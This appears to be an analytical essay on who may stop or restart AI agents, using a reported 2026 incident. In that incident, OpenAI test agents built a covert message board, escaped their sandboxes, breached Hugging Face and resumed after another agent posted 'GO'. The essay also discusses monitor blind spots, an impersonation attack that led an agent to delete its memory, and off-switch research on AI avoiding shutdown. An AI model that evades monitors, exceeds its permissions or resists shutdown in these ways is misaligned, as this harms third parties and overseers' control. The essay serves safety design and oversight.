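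Public authorities can also settle that kind of disagreement, but on a much larger scale. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, one of the taxi companies, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Only a single agency could order this stop, which covered the whole fleet. The suspension came too late to help the pedestrian, so people in front of a car still need a stop that works at once.

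Passengers, police officers and bystanders would each need a different kind of stop. If a passenger feels ill, the car should usually pull over at the next safe place instead of halting in a traffic lane, much as a train would continue to the next station. A pedestrian who sees a child behind the car needs it to stop immediately. A police officer may need it to stay where it is until the road is clear, and so also needs some control over the restart. Letting bystanders stop the car can endanger passengers, because a stranger could use the stop to trap someone inside. The car therefore needs to identify who is requesting the stop, unless the danger is too close to allow time for that.

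### Fines, hidden buttons, gentler stops and requests

These remedies affect the two kinds of error differently. A fine should deter only malicious stops, but it can also worry honest passengers. Hiding the button prevents some pranks but also some rescues. A gentler stop doesn't discourage anyone from pressing the button, and it makes each mistaken stop less harmful. That makes it the most attractive of the four remedies when the danger allows a few extra seconds, but it is the wrong choice when a shirt is caught in the steps and the machine has to stop faster.

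Turning the command into a request lets a trained person weed out false alarms, but it limits how reliable the stop can be. Let *r* be the chance that the person receiving a request responds properly and in time. If *n* witnesses each fail to act with probability *m*, the chance that the danger goes unanswered is

1 − r·(1 − mⁿ)

In the invented factory, 20 witnesses who each failed 90 percent of the time together missed 12 percent of emergencies. If their presses went to a supervisor who responded properly 80 percent of the time, 30 percent would be missed. Even with a thousand witnesses, 20 percent would be missed, because the supervisor would still fail one time in five. Extra witnesses can also lower r, the chance of a proper response, as the seven alarms at Holland Park did.

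An operator of an AI service who lets a million users request a stop would face the same limit. Allowing the requests would carry little risk, since none of them would halt anything by itself, but someone would have to read them, and a real emergency might produce thousands at once. The display in the driver's cab was confusing with seven. An operator could group duplicate requests and show which part of the system each one concerned, neither of which the driver's equipment did well. It could also immediately tell users that their request had arrived and what would happen next. London Underground's guidance similarly called for an announcement within 30 seconds when a train stood still between stations.

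The outcome of an unanswered request matters as much as r. On Toyota's line, an unanswered pull stops the line at the fixed position. On the Underground, if an alarm goes unanswered between stations, the train still continues to the next platform, at most a few minutes away. An AI agent has no similar stopping point unless its designers build one in, for example by making it pause at a set point in the task if a request is still unanswered. Otherwise, an unanswered request changes nothing, and the users who sent it may look for their own way to stop the system.

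## How AI laboratories assign stopping and restarting

Employees of an AI laboratory receive the warnings and can stop an agent long before the public hears of a problem. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has published a detailed record of several such decisions. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents misbehaving three times before the break-in. The first two times, the agents carried on. The third time, staff shut down a server and rebuilt it, and the tests were running again two days later.

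### Three warnings before the attack

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that in many tests had no internet access and no link to other agents. They could fetch software packages through an internal server running a program called Artifactory. On May 12, an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and agents gradually came to use the server as a message board. By May 26, they were also using it to reach the internet.

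Around that date, "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's August technical report. In its account of these weeks, OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whether the team could have stopped the run. Almost six weeks later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the board.

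On June 27 a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find an open one. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find weaknesses in software and exploit them. They saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Even so, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

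These responders knew about the behaviour that mattered most, so better detection alone would not have changed the outcome. They may have thought that agents with instructions to hack were just taking the test, much as the operators at DuPont's La Porte plant mistook a new danger for a familiar nuisance. More seriously, they seem to have missed that agents had made themselves administrators of the server the evening before. Staff apparently discovered this only on July 5.

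It isn't clear who could have stopped the run on June 27. "Advised" suggests that the decision belonged to someone else, perhaps the researchers in charge of the test. But in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the on-call staff "determined" that the run could continue, which would mean the decision was theirs. A worried responder who could only advise would have had to persuade someone else to stop the run. If the on-call staff could stop it themselves, letting more people do so would have helped only if one of them judged the danger differently.

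Either way, stopping should have been cheap, because the run was an internal test with no customers. If an unneeded halt cost $50,000 in delayed work and an attack on another company cost $10 million, stopping would have been worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeded 0.5 percent. Both figures are invented, but the responders would have needed to think an attack likely only if delaying an internal test were extremely expensive.

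### The restart on July 7

The agents' activity overloaded the server, which failed late on July 4. The next day, responders found an unauthorized administrator account and other signs that agents had taken over the server. This time the responders had the authority to act, at least over the server, and they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials the same day. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on July 6, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

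The rebuild closed the known route to administrator access. It also wiped the message board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The repair may have looked sound at first, since three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again. That afternoon they had a new message board, built by writing messages into folder names.

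The model behind most of this activity had trained while the first board was in use, and rebuilding the server could not remove anything it had learned from that. Replacing a conveyor's guard usually fixes the problem, because a conveyor doesn't learn to get around its guard. People approving an AI agent's restart have to determine whether the fault was in the surroundings, the model or both.

A review like the one at Salem might have delayed the restart, because anyone reconstructing events on the server would probably have found the June 27 alert.

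OpenAI hasn't named whoever approved the July 7 restart. The leaders handling the incident didn't know about the board, although a team had seen it in May and responders had found it in June. Letting only a few people restart a system is meant to make restarts more careful, but it can leave the decision to people who lack information that others have.

Personal locks avoid this problem in machine maintenance. If each team with an unresolved worry could have placed a similar hold on the tests, the people planning the restart would have had to talk to those teams first. But a team would have placed a hold only if it thought its worry deserved one, and the June responders had just advised against stopping.

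### Five and a half hours on July 19

Agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and at times they waited or proceeded based on messages from one another. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer concerned about its own data.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of accounts on the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool, and took control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud.

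Some of the delay may have come from staff not knowing what to stop. The alert concerned accounts on a server, and staff only later connected it to ExploitGym. A conveyor's stop button is on the conveyor itself, but the responders had to work out which of many running tests was responsible. OpenAI is now developing tools that let responders find and halt tests by the type of task or agent.

OpenAI then widened the stop over ten days. It shut down the container service that it used for training on July 20, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. By July 23 it had reported that all work involving the family of models was shut down. On July 25 it stopped training and running the main model and those derived from it. Four days later it shut down another version from the same family that staff had missed, which shows that a button meant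 to halt "every copy" needs a complete list of copies.

Some OpenAI staff knew by late May that agents were getting around their restrictions, but nobody at the company found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face until July 20. Press accounts seem to conflict because they emphasize different parts of this timeline. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) emphasizes that the company learned of the breach a week after it happened, while Axios emphasizes warnings from weeks before.

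Forlini also writes that the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. This is compatible with the June alert, which reached on-call responders. Nobody needed to know about Hugging Face to stop the agents in June, because the agents were already outside their limits. OpenAI is a little inconsistent about its own responsibility. It writes in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the shorter account it published the same day, it writes that they "should have".

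### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI first described its new rule for serious alerts on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and repeated it on August 26. Automated monitors examine agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors flag something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page safety, security and research staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

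Fortune (2026) describes this as a procedure under which staff must pause "immediately" once the half hour is up. OpenAI's own wording is softer. It states what people are expected to do, but does not provide for the run to stop automatically when the time ends.

On August 26 OpenAI also promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", but it didn't publish a list of those people. Staff who receive a page now have explicit authority to end the experiment. It is still unclear whether other employees may stop a run that worries them, and the team that noticed the message board in May may have been in that position.

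On June 27 the run continued because nobody made a convincing case for stopping it, but under the new rule a run with a top-level alert should stop unless somebody makes a convincing case for continuing. If "convincing" means being 99 percent sure that the alert is false, a responder should pause the run whenever she puts the chance of danger above 1 percent. By the earlier break-even formula, that policy is right if a missed stop does 99 times as much harm as an unwanted one. If being 95 percent sure is enough, the ratio is 19.

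The half-hour rule also makes stopping easier for the responder. She can tell a colleague that half an hour has passed and she still isn't sure, without having to say that his experiment is dangerous. The intensive care nurse who always stopped for a mismatched label had the same advantage. People who want the run to continue now have to produce the evidence, and they usually know the experiment better than she does.

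But the burden shifts only for the most severe alerts. Below that level, a run can continue while people decide what to do, so a disagreement about stopping can become one about the alert's severity. The port sweep on June 27 might not have been rated severe enough to shift the burden.

Agents can also do a lot in half an hour. At 04:38 UTC on July 11, agents first extracted confidential settings from a Hugging Face machine, and working credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. If the alert and the response each take the full 30 minutes, the pause comes an hour after the monitors surface the problem.

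OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so a new kind of incident would be a harder test. People who are paged also still have to decide what to do, as the responders in June showed.

### What false alarms would cost

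CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how many false alerts have led to interventions. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, with large differences between workloads.

Suppose a laboratory gets five false top-level alerts a week, and responders prove four of them false within 30 minutes. The fifth leads to an unwanted pause. If each pause costs $50,000, the pauses would cost $2.6 million a year, which is worth paying if the rule prevents a $10 million missed stop at least once every four years or so.

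OpenAI eventually wants a "fully autonomous" shutdown for severe problems. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people paged don't respond soon, as Toyota's line stops when a worker's pull of the cord goes unanswered.

A fully autonomous shutdown goes further, because it stops the run before people investigate. In the invented laboratory, all five false alerts would cause a pause. If restarting were slow and each pause still cost $50,000, the yearly cost would rise to $13 million. If staff could clear four of the five within half an hour and restart those runs for $5,000 each, the yearly cost would be about $3.6 million. That is about $1 million a year more than the laboratory would pay if agents kept running while people decided.

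People would then mostly decide whether to restart runs, which suits "few may restart". The new risk is that a responder who restarts four harmless runs a week may start approving restarts without much thought, and a real emergency will look the same as the harmless cases.

OpenAI already uses a smaller version of this arrangement for staff who work with an AI model over long sessions. According to OpenAI, a monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to review it, and the user can let the model continue if the alarm was false. False alarms therefore cause little disruption. But the person who most wants the work finished also decides whether to restart it, which may be acceptable for one session but would be a poor rule for an agent that has just left its sandbox.

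### The rule's test on September 20

The new rule faced a serious test a month after OpenAI announced it. On September 20, an agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot.

Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) reports that the agent got its first outside answer at 9:50, the monitor raised its highest alert at 10:02, and a reviewer saw the alert at 10:05. The automatic shutdown failed, and someone stopped the run by hand at 12:34. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the same sequence with slightly rounder figures.

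Under the 30-minute rule, the run should have stopped by about 10:35. The alert was genuine, so nobody could have shown it to be false. The staff missed the deadline by two hours even though they had the alert, the authority to act on it and a working manual stop.

Infobae reports that the failed shutdown left people unsure whether the run needed stopping. This is a weakness of putting an automatic stop before a human one. If people expect the automatic stop to trigger in serious cases, they may take its failure to trigger as a sign that the case isn't serious.

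Suppose the automatic stop works 95 percent of the time, and people alone fail to stop a dangerous run 20 percent of the time. If the two failures are independent, only 1 percent of dangerous runs continue. If the automatic stop's failure confuses people and they then fail 60 percent of the time, 3 percent of dangerous runs continue. Having both layers still helps, but much less than designers would have calculated by assuming independence.

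The severity ratings were unreliable too. OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, and the monitors had rated some of them too low, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. In some cases, an agent's failure to obtain the information it wanted was treated as a sign that it had failed to get out. A rule that applies only to top-level alerts doesn't protect against an escape that the monitor rates as minor.

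OpenAI later introduced a system called Control Room, which puts the stop in the software that runs its research models. Each job gets an identification number, and the software checks with Control Room before it answers a request from that job. Once someone stops the job, the model's output to it ends within 35 seconds. The job's own program may keep running, but the stop doesn't depend on the experiment's code shutting itself down properly.

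Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d'IA* reports that either a researcher or a monitor can order a stop, and that in severe cases the monitor doesn't have to wait for a person. A job needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough, before it can run agents. Starting is therefore harder than stopping, so the design is fairly close to "anyone may stop, few may restart", except that only some of the staff and their monitors may order a stop. It is less clear who may restart a stopped job.

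If Control Room fails, it blocks every research job that depends on it until it is working again. Like the Metropolitan Railway's driver, the software treats a missing signal as a danger signal, so one bug or one saboteur can cause an unwanted stop across the laboratory's research.

The 35 seconds also begin only when someone gives the order, and on September 20, two and a half hours passed before anyone gave it. No independent body has published a check of how well Control Room works.

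### How paused work restarted

OpenAI also stopped much larger pieces of work in 2026, and it attached different conditions to restarting them.

| | Internal trial of a long-running model | Summer training pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stopped** | Staff access to one model | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models intended for release | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models |
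| **Condition for restarting** | New tests, closer monitoring and more control for users | Stronger isolation and monitoring, checked for each workload separately | Validated fixes and further attempts to break out |
| **What came back** | Limited access | Some workloads; the largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26 | Training and internal use on October 1, but not the run that escaped |

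OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company tested the repair in the trial. OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. A replay covers only known failures, but it is a better basis for restarting than the July 7 decision had.

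In its summer pause, right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped only the frontier models in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then decided workload by workload what else could resume, starting with safety and alignment work. As with the Boeing 737 MAX, a general approval wasn't enough, and each workload had to meet the new requirements before it could run. Restarting in stages also limits the damage if the repair is incomplete.

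Reports differ on when the September pause began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided to pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. TechSpot links the pause to the September 20 escape. OpenAI's count supports TechSpot's account. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began. Some work may have stopped right after the escape and the rest on September 25.

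OpenAI said in September that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. To test the safeguards, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, moving between systems and reaching the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they used. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a lower standard than finding no route at all, but probably a more realistic one.

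OpenAI announced the October 1 restart on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Until then, outsiders who wanted to question the restart had no announcement to respond to. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

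OpenAI imposed both training pauses on itself, wrote the conditions for restarting, and judged whether it had met them, while each week of a pause delayed its research. It has an internal Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to its leadership, and a committee of its foundation's board that oversees safety. Like Salem's independent reviewers, these bodies give someone other than the research teams a say, but Salem also answered to a regulator.

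### Rules at other laboratories

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to have published any rule on which employees may halt a training run or a test, or who must approve restarting it. They may have internal rules, and their staff might stop runs regularly. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, but the withdrawal followed a government order, so it doesn't show whether the company has such rules.

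More is public about how Anthropic detects trouble. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the company has focused more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown. Its monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, delay a risky action and alert a person. In a test with 40 simulated attacks and ten monitoring trials, the monitors always caught 8 of the attacks and always missed 20.

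If each trial had given an independent, even chance of catching an attack, fewer than one attack in a thousand would have escaped all ten. The monitors evidently had blind spots that repeated trials didn't fix, just as adding sensors doesn't fix a fault they all share. Under a rule such as OpenAI's, which gives people 30 minutes after an alert, the 30 minutes would never have started for half of these attacks. Stopping them would have required an employee who noticed something the monitors had missed and had the authority to stop the run.

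## Whether an AI agent should obey a stop from anyone

Anyone can stop a conveyor by pressing its red button, because the button cuts the power. A person who wants to stop an AI agent may only be able to send it a message, which the agent can weigh against other considerations. It may check who sent the message, conclude that the sender is mistaken, or carry on working. OpenAI's Control Room avoids this problem by cutting off the model's output from outside, so the agent cannot refuse. But customers, bystanders and most of an owner's colleagues have no access to such a control and can only ask the agent to stop.

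### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an agent designed to benefit a person has a reason to let her switch it off. The agent has a plan whose value to her, U, it doesn't know for certain. It can do one of three things:

- It can carry out the plan without asking, which gives her U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.
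- It can announce the plan and wait. She then lets it go ahead, which gives her U, or switches the agent off, which gives her 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets a plan of value U go ahead. Compared with the better of the first two options, waiting gains

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the values that the agent thinks U might have.

Suppose an agent is about to move a company's customer records to a new system. It estimates an 80 percent chance that the move will go well, which would be worth 10, and a 20 percent chance that the move will corrupt the records, which would be worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.8·10 − 0.2·20 = 4 on average. A person who always judged correctly would allow the good move and stop the bad one, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.8·10 = 8 on average, and the agent does better by leaving the off switch enabled.

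If she misjudges the move with probability e, whether it is good or bad, waiting is worth 8·(1 − e) − 4·e, or 8 − 12e.

| Her chance of judging wrongly | Value of waiting for her | Gain over acting without asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | +4 |
| 10% | 6.8 | +2.8 |
| 33% | 4 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | −2 |

If a person is right only 50 percent of the time, her decision is no better than a coin toss and contains no information about the records. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being switched off by such a decision to being struck by lightning. An agent has a reason to accept a person's correction only because her choice depends on whether the plan is good.

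The agent's own confidence matters just as much. If it puts the chance of a good move at 99 percent, acting without asking is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the chance that the person with the switch is wrong. Waiting is then better only if she is wrong less than 2 percent of the time. An agent that is completely certain gains nothing from anybody's judgment, and it has a reason to disable the switch if she might ever err.

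Designers can't solve this by making the agent doubt everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that an agent that is too uncertain will keep asking and get little done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from.

The game is also limited to one decision and one person, whose choice is the agent's only source of information about U. An agent that could learn about U in some other way might do better by disabling the switch, finding out, and then deciding. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to people who can't observe everything, and finds that an AI may then avoid shutdown even though it seeks to maximize the human's payoff. Most people who might use an open stop on an AI agent would also have incomplete information, like a bystander who sees old records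 disappearing but doesn't know about the backup.

### Orders from imperfect people

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a long series of orders instead of a single decision. The robot learns what a person values from the orders she gives, and decides each time whether to obey. The paper proves that if she sometimes gives bad orders, a robot acting on the best estimate of her preferences does better than one that always obeys. In the long run it obeys her only when she is right. The more often she errs, the more it eventually gains from disobeying, although her errors also make it slower to learn what she wants.

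This case for letting agents overrule people rests on a proof that assumes the robot has a correct model of what the person might care about. When Milli and colleagues removed some of the relevant considerations from the model in simulations, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could end up doing worse than a robot that followed every order. Adding irrelevant considerations was much less harmful. The robot became more obedient and still did better than one that followed every order.

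In the example of the customer records, the agent's model might include speed and cost but not privacy. A request to stop for privacy reasons would then look like a mistake. If the agent received ten such requests, it would see each one as a separate mistake, when together they ought to make it suspect that its model is missing something.

Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to check its model of human preferences. The robot obeys every order at first, and checks whether any preferences it can represent would make that order sensible. If it often finds none, its model is probably wrong, so it keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

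In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) consider when a machine should refuse a person's order. They accept that machines are sometimes wrong too, and that people should sometimes reject a refusal. People can only reject a refusal to stop if they have another way to stop the machine, so a stop that the agent may decline needs a backup that works without its agreement.

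### A stranger or a child at the button

An agent could treat a stop message as evidence and ask how likely the sender would be to send it if nothing were wrong. With the payoffs above, the agent should go ahead with the records only if the chance of corruption is below 10 / (10 + 20), or 33 percent. Before the stop message arrives, that chance is 20 percent. The figures for the senders are made up.

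| Sender | Says stop if the move is bad | Says stop if the move is good | Chance that the move is bad, given the message | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful colleague | 90% | 5% | 82% | Stops |
| Stranger with little understanding of the task | 50% | 30% | 29% | Continues |
| Child pressing at random | 50% | 50% | 20% | Continues |

This fails when the agent is overconfident. If it initially puts the chance of corruption at 1 percent, a stop from the careful colleague raises this to only 15 percent, and the agent ignores her too. People most need the stop when the agent is wrong about what it is doing, but if it is also confident, it will find a reason to ignore the stop.

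The agent can also misjudge the person sending a stop. A child who knows nothing about conveyors may be the only person who can see a hand caught in the rollers. Perez separates authority to stop a system from what he calls epistemic standing, meaning whose knowledge counts. A stranger with no authority over an agent may still know that it is emailing the wrong patients.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example that seems to support ignoring a child who asks the car to stop. A driverless car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and they think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Milli and colleagues use a similar example, in which a child accidentally turns on a car's manual driving mode. But manual mode is very different from an off switch, because it gives the child control of a moving car. The off switch only takes control away from the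 car, so it is dangerous only if stopping is dangerous, for example because the car would halt in a traffic lane instead of pulling over.

In the off-switch game, switching off is final and always worth 0, so obeying a needless stop loses the whole value of the plan. If someone can restart the agent, a needless stop usually causes only a delay. Suppose the delay does 1 unit of harm and a corrupted set of records still does 20. The agent should then halt whenever the chance of corruption is above 1 / (1 + 20), or about 5 percent. It should therefore stop for the colleague, the stranger and the child, and arguably it should have asked somebody before it started.

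When a halt does little harm, it is therefore much less important to know who is asking. The agent can also have a fixed duty to halt for anyone who can reach it, without weighing the request. People decide beforehand who can reach it, as the factory does when it admits someone to the floor. Similarly, the designers of the toddler's car can keep the switch out of reach, or make it bring the car to the side of the road, so that the car never has to assess the toddler.

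A duty to obey a stop from anyone will sometimes reward malice. In the model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, deferring to a person can help only if that person is, on average, more likely to let a plan proceed when the plan is better. A saboteur is less likely to, because more valuable work is a more attractive target. But an agent that decides for itself who is a saboteur can be overconfident in that judgment. The operator is in a better position to block an account that keeps halting the agent for no reason, just as a factory can send a prankster home. The duty is hardest to defend when a million strangers can reach an agent and any of them could halt it for everybody.

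### What an agent learns from being stopped

Agents that learn by trial and error may also change their behaviour after people stop them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so the robot gets nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. In a worse case, an agent could learn to disable its stop button.

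Letting anyone stop the robot could make this worse, because more people would interrupt it. Even in dry weather, if a dozen bystanders each needlessly stopped the robot on one trip in twenty, its average reward outdoors would fall to about 0.54, and it would learn to avoid work near people.

Orseau and Armstrong propose keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns about its task. An interruption temporarily forces the agent to behave differently, but the agent goes on learning as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, already do this. Q-learning values each action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so it doesn't matter if an interruption forces a different one. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually followed, so interruptions affect its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use the action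 that the agent would have chosen by itself.

Their guarantee requires that, early in training, the agent sometimes carries on after someone presses the button, because constant interruptions could keep it from exploring enough to learn the task. The chance that a press works then rises towards certainty. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but a real emergency stop has to work the first time someone presses it.

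They also left open whether other kinds of learning can be adapted as easily, such as policy search, which includes most reinforcement learning for language models. They intended the agent to be interruptible only in the ways its designers specify, not "by anyone at any time". So their result makes a stop open to anyone less harmful to what an agent learns, but does not show that designers should provide one.

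### A stranger using the owner's name

The agents in these models weigh payoffs correctly or learn in a well-defined way, but agents built on language models can fail more crudely. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make such agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual computer, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, and could edit the files that contained its memory and instructions.

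One agent, Ash, belonged to a man named Chris. Another researcher asked Ash for private information, and Ash refused and told him to ask the owner. The researcher then changed his display name to "Chris". This didn't work in the same channel, because Discord gives each account a permanent number and Ash noticed that the number hadn't changed. So the researcher opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted him as its owner because of his display name and tone.

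He asked for a shutdown, and Ash began to prepare one. Shapira and colleagues write in their summary that Ash complied, but the caption to their screenshot describes only the preparation. He also had Ash delete the files holding its memory, character, tool settings and records of dealing with people. He changed its name and gave himself administrative access.

The three kinds of request do very different damage when they come from a stranger, so Ash should not necessarily have obeyed only Chris.

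| Request | Result if the sender is a stranger | What the owner needs to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The work waits | A restart |
| Delete memory and settings | The agent loses its records and its instructions | A backup that the agent could not delete |
| Hand over administrative access | The stranger can give further orders as the owner | Control of the computer from outside the agent |

An agent should halt for anyone, but delete files or grant access only for someone whose identity it has verified. It should treat these requests separately even when they arrive in a single message. Similarly, a stranger can press the red button on a conveyor to stop the belt, but pressing it doesn't remove the guards or give the stranger access to the building. Halting first would even have protected Chris, since an agent that has really stopped can't delete its files.

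In another test, a researcher called Alex was angry that Ash had named him in a public post without asking, and he used this mistake to demand more and more. Ash removed names from its memory, showed him what it had removed, and finally agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered again whenever someone new wrote. After more than an hour, Chris told Ash that the server was Ash's own, and Ash agreed at once to stay.

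One message from Chris was enough to undo Ash's promise to leave. The message did not by itself restore what Ash had removed from its memory, which is another reason to keep a halt separate from a deletion. The episode also shows that an agent's promise to stop means little unless something enforces it. A pressed emergency stop stays engaged until someone releases it, but Ash had no way to ignore incoming messages. When an agent agrees to halt, the software around it therefore needs to stop delivering work until somebody releases the agent.

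These are single cases from an exploratory study designed to find failures. They show that an agent can behave like this, but not how often agents do.

### An agent that resumed on "GO"

Ash stopped and gave things up too readily. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, another agent continued too readily. It was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems when it wrote in its reasoning that its task didn't cover harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. OpenAI reports that a second agent then posted "GO" on the agents' shared message board, with a deadline of six minutes. The first agent called this authorization and continued.

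The second agent had no authority to approve going ahead, because it was another test subject and neither agent had permission to be on those servers. Its "GO" also did not address the doubt that had made the first agent pause.

The agents treated requests to wait just as inconsistently. One asked the others to hold while it prepared to copy data out of Hugging Face, and they did. Another complained that its peers' work was blocking its own and that they had ignored its requests to pause. Neither agent's request was about safety, and the first helped the attack. But a veto from a peer could also do good. One agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited the others to consent or object, and one of them rejected the idea as manipulation.

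OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, which would have helped with "GO". But if the training doesn't distinguish between kinds of instruction, it could also teach a model to ignore a bystander who tells it to stop. OpenAI is also rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible, which should help counteract that.

### A stricter test for resuming

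A doubtful message can be enough reason for an agent to halt but far from enough for it to restart. If the message is false, halting loses some time, while restarting may lead the agent to do what someone stopped it from doing.

A paused agent also starts with more reason to think that its next step is harmful. Suppose that its doubts put the chance of harm at 60 percent. A peer that wants the attack to succeed would post "GO" whether or not the step was allowed, so the message leaves the chance at 60 percent. If the message instead comes from a responsible person who knows the limits of the task, and who would approve 90 percent of acceptable steps and 2 percent of harmful ones, the chance falls to about 3 percent. The agent could then resume a step like moving the records, where the limit was 33 percent when stopping was final and 5 percent when it only caused a delay. Even 3 percent may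 be too high for a step that could damage another company.

An open restart is even more dangerous when there are many agents. If a hundred agents share a message board and each independently has a 3 percent chance of wrongly posting "GO", a paused agent that accepts the message from any of them has a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one wrong "GO". This is the unilateralist's curse again. It also affects an open stop, but a needless halt is usually much easier to correct than a needless restart.

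The six-minute deadline should have counted against the message. A person who sees an agent deleting files may have only seconds to stop it, so it makes sense to let her do so without giving reasons. Restarts are rarely that urgent unless the halt itself is causing harm, as it might in a hospital. Someone who needs a paused agent to resume within minutes should have to explain why.

A restart requires more than proof of identity. If Chris tells Ash to continue without knowing why it stopped, he is only guessing that the reason was a bad one. When the agent asks to continue, it should give its reason for stopping, and the reply should address that reason. An owner also can't settle every doubt. OpenAI could have told its agent to resume the test, but only Hugging Face could have given it permission to run code on Hugging Face's servers.

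### Requests to restrain and requests to unlock

Developers partly control these responses by writing documents that describe how a model should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* applies to its mainline Claude models for general use, but some of its specialized models don't fully fit it. Anthropic describes three kinds of "principals" whose wishes Claude has to balance: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and end users.

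A ranking like this is a natural way to decide who may give an agent more freedom, but it is less suited to deciding who may stop one, because the person who notices the danger may not be any of the three in the ranking. She may be receiving an email from the agent, or she may be a patient whose records it is moving. If the agent gives her message less weight because she isn't a principal, the ability to stop it is restricted, whether or not anyone intended that.

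Under a rule that follows the reasoning above, an agent that received "stop sending these" from an unknown sender would halt, keep its files as they are, and tell its owner. If the same sender wrote "the owner says you may skip the approval step", the agent would not act on the message until it had confirmed this with the owner. Some requests are harder to classify. "Stop checking with your supervisor" is worded as a stop but removes a restraint, and "stop the backup" halts one program but makes a later mistake worse. The agent has to judge each request by what it would allow to happen, even when it contains the word "stop".

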